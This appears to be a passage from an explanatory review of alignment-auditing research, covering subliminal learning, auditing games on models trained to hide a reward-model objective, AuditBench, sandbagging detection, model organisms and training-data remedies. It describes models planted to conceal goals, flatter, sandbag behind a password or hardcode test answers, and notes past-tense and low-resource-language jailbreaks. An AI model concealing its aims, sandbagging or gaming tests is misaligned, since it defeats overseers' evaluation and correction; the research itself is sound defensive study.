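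The numbers contain a trace of the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. The random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three versions of Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. A statistician might notice an unusual number of 7s, but would have no reason to connect them with cats.

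Testing the teacher does not reveal everything it will pass on either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for each next token. When the statement came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but the students acquired much less of it. Anyone who trains a model on another model's output therefore has a reason to find out how the other model was trained, as well as what it outputs.

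Asking the student about animals exposes the trait immediately, if the tester thinks to ask. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that even then, most of these experiments can't distinguish a preference for cats from a stronger tendency to mention them. The paper's method identifies the trait from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, which could help a tester who doesn't know what to ask.

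### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues compared different kinds of access in an *auditing game*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats a version of it on Llama 3.3 70B.

The model's training began with invented documents about *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. The documents claimed that these programs had 52 odd preferences, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to satisfy many of these preferences, and a last stage taught it not to reveal this. The copy made for the replication also satisfied preferences that it had encountered only in the documents. This suggests that it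 had learned the general aim of satisfying reward models' preferences and not just a list of habits.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They could search the training text and inspect sparse autoencoder features as well as question the model. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

This fits the critics' case well, but four teams are little evidence. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team without access was still one in four. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because it included documents that openly described the preferences. A fault that arose by accident would probably leave no such description.

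Researchers can also study outputs in ways other than conversation. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the preferences. When the model continued a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples did. At that rate, 20 attempts would produce at least one clue 91% of the time. Both methods failed almost completely on the replicated model, so their success depends on how the model learned to conceal the preferences.

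### Repeating the game with more models

An AI investigator can play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people can't because they already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%.

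In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, each in four ways. Some models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour and others from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

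The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose opening words the investigator's tool had supplied | 51.6% |
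| Chat, and an attempt to make the model's activations more "honest" | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only outputs. In each, a second language model writes a wide range of prompts and returns all the replies. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them.

Tools that used the model's internals helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse. In one model, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoder features, up from 1, but in 15 with two of the output tools. No internal tool helped expose a model that gave only positive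 feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write user messages exposed it, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

Sometimes the investigator had internal evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

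These results contradict any simple claim that looking inside a model works better than questioning it. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the results don't show that knowledge of training is useless. The output tools seem to have worked partly by recovering that data. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, and the invented Anthropic employees resembled the users in the training conversations. A tester with only an ordinary chat window might not be able to use either technique.

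### When a model hides what it can do

Internal evidence worked somewhat better in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The fault was *sandbagging*, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two.

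After a combined 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the investigators classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Reading outputs helped little because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, down to its probabilities for each token. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, for example about an innocent model that the opposing team had taught to overuse double negatives.

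In a second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. So although the investigators had found a way to remove the sandbagging, they still classified only two of the five models correctly. With one group of investigators and so few models, Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often any of these methods would succeed elsewhere.

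### The same quirk, planted differently

Nearly all these comparisons use *model organisms*, models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the way a fault is planted affects how easily researchers can find it. The team trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

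They used seven training methods and adjusted each until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most methods added a separate round of training to a finished model. The most realistic one altered part of the data in the preference training that OLMo's developers had used.

The team then tried four ways of finding the quirk by examining the model's internals. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between training methods, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often did not do so for another. With OLMo, the realistic method usually gave the lowest or second-lowest score. Changing how the researchers generated the training data also affected the results, but shuffling the data made little difference.

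The team made 96 more models by training a different base model on the outputs of a model with the quirk. These showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the oracle identified it only 16.3% of the time, against 41.1% for the original 61. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to interpret partly because they are trained on unnatural text, whose style was absent from the second group's training data.

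Models matched on how often they show a quirk can still differ in other ways, and the researchers accept that small behavioural differences remained. But strength of behaviour can't explain the large gaps. A method's success rate on one set of model organisms therefore depends on how those models were trained as well as on the method. A developer can't assume that an oracle that works on planted quirks will work on a fault that developed over months of ordinary training.

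The same caution applies to methods that study only outputs. In AuditBench, continuing plain text succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models, but the advantage of such tools largely disappeared on the hardest. AuditBench also did not control for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many different ways, though their evidence comes from small models with harmless quirks.

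### Changing what the model learns

Finding a cause is most useful if it lets developers prevent the fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to do this with preference data, the pairs of better and worse responses that developers use in post-training. They first use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that are more common in the preferred responses. A developer can then decide which of these the model should learn. For instance, if the preferred responses are more accurate and more flattering, the developer might want the model to learn only the accuracy.

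Their reasoning starts from a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally probable, but the reward for the flattering one is 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training makes it e² times as probable as the other, or about 7.4 times. One remedy is to subtract a score for the unwanted concept:

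corrected reward = reward − λ × concept score

If λ times the score is 1 for the flattering response and 0 for the other, the two stay equally probable. Developers can also filter out the data that teaches flattery, or add a direction for flattery to the activations during training. Another option is *inoculation prompting*, in which they explicitly ask for flattery in the training prompts. The model can then learn to flatter in response to that request, and may be less likely to flatter people once the request is gone.

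To test these remedies, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the data used to train Llama-3.1-8B so that it taught an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or excessive formality. All four remedies could greatly reduce the traits, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. Because the researchers knew which trait they had planted, this experiment tested prevention but not discovery. The method has also helped to reveal a problem that was not planted, which is that training on Dolci, the open preference data used for Olmo 3, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

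Developers can also act earlier, by filtering pre-training text. O'Brien and colleagues have worked on this approach, which Biderman and colleagues cite as an example of a more robust safeguard. In general, a developer chooses a dangerous subject and leaves out the documents that teach it. If the model never learns the facts, a clever prompt can't simply make it repeat them.

Filtering relies on knowing which documents produce the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. Dangerous knowledge might survive in documents that seem unrelated, just as the circle of months survived the removal of every direct link between them. Subliminal learning is harder to filter out, because student models still acquired a preference for cats after every reference to cats was removed from their training data.

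### Why developers still repair finished models

Many developers would reply that repairing a model after training is often good enough, and faster than filtering its pre-training data, which means repeating the longest phase of training. Research on emergent misalignment supports them. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. These repairs did not require knowing about the toxic persona.

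Those percentages make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still more common than normal after further training. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on health advice had mainly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to subjects other than code.

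Biderman and colleagues accept that developers can't wait for a full theory before dealing with urgent harms, but they describe how fragile fixes made after training can be. People have got past safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it. Removing memorised text from a finished model often makes the model worse overall, because the same components produce both the memorised text and ordinary language. Some fixes only remove a function. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google spent years trying to correct the system and eventually stopped it from recognising primates at all.

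Taylor and colleagues nevertheless recommend training a model on correct answers to the test as a short-term fix for sandbagging. Developers can do this even if they don't know whether the model is hiding anything. The AI Security Institute warns that this may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.
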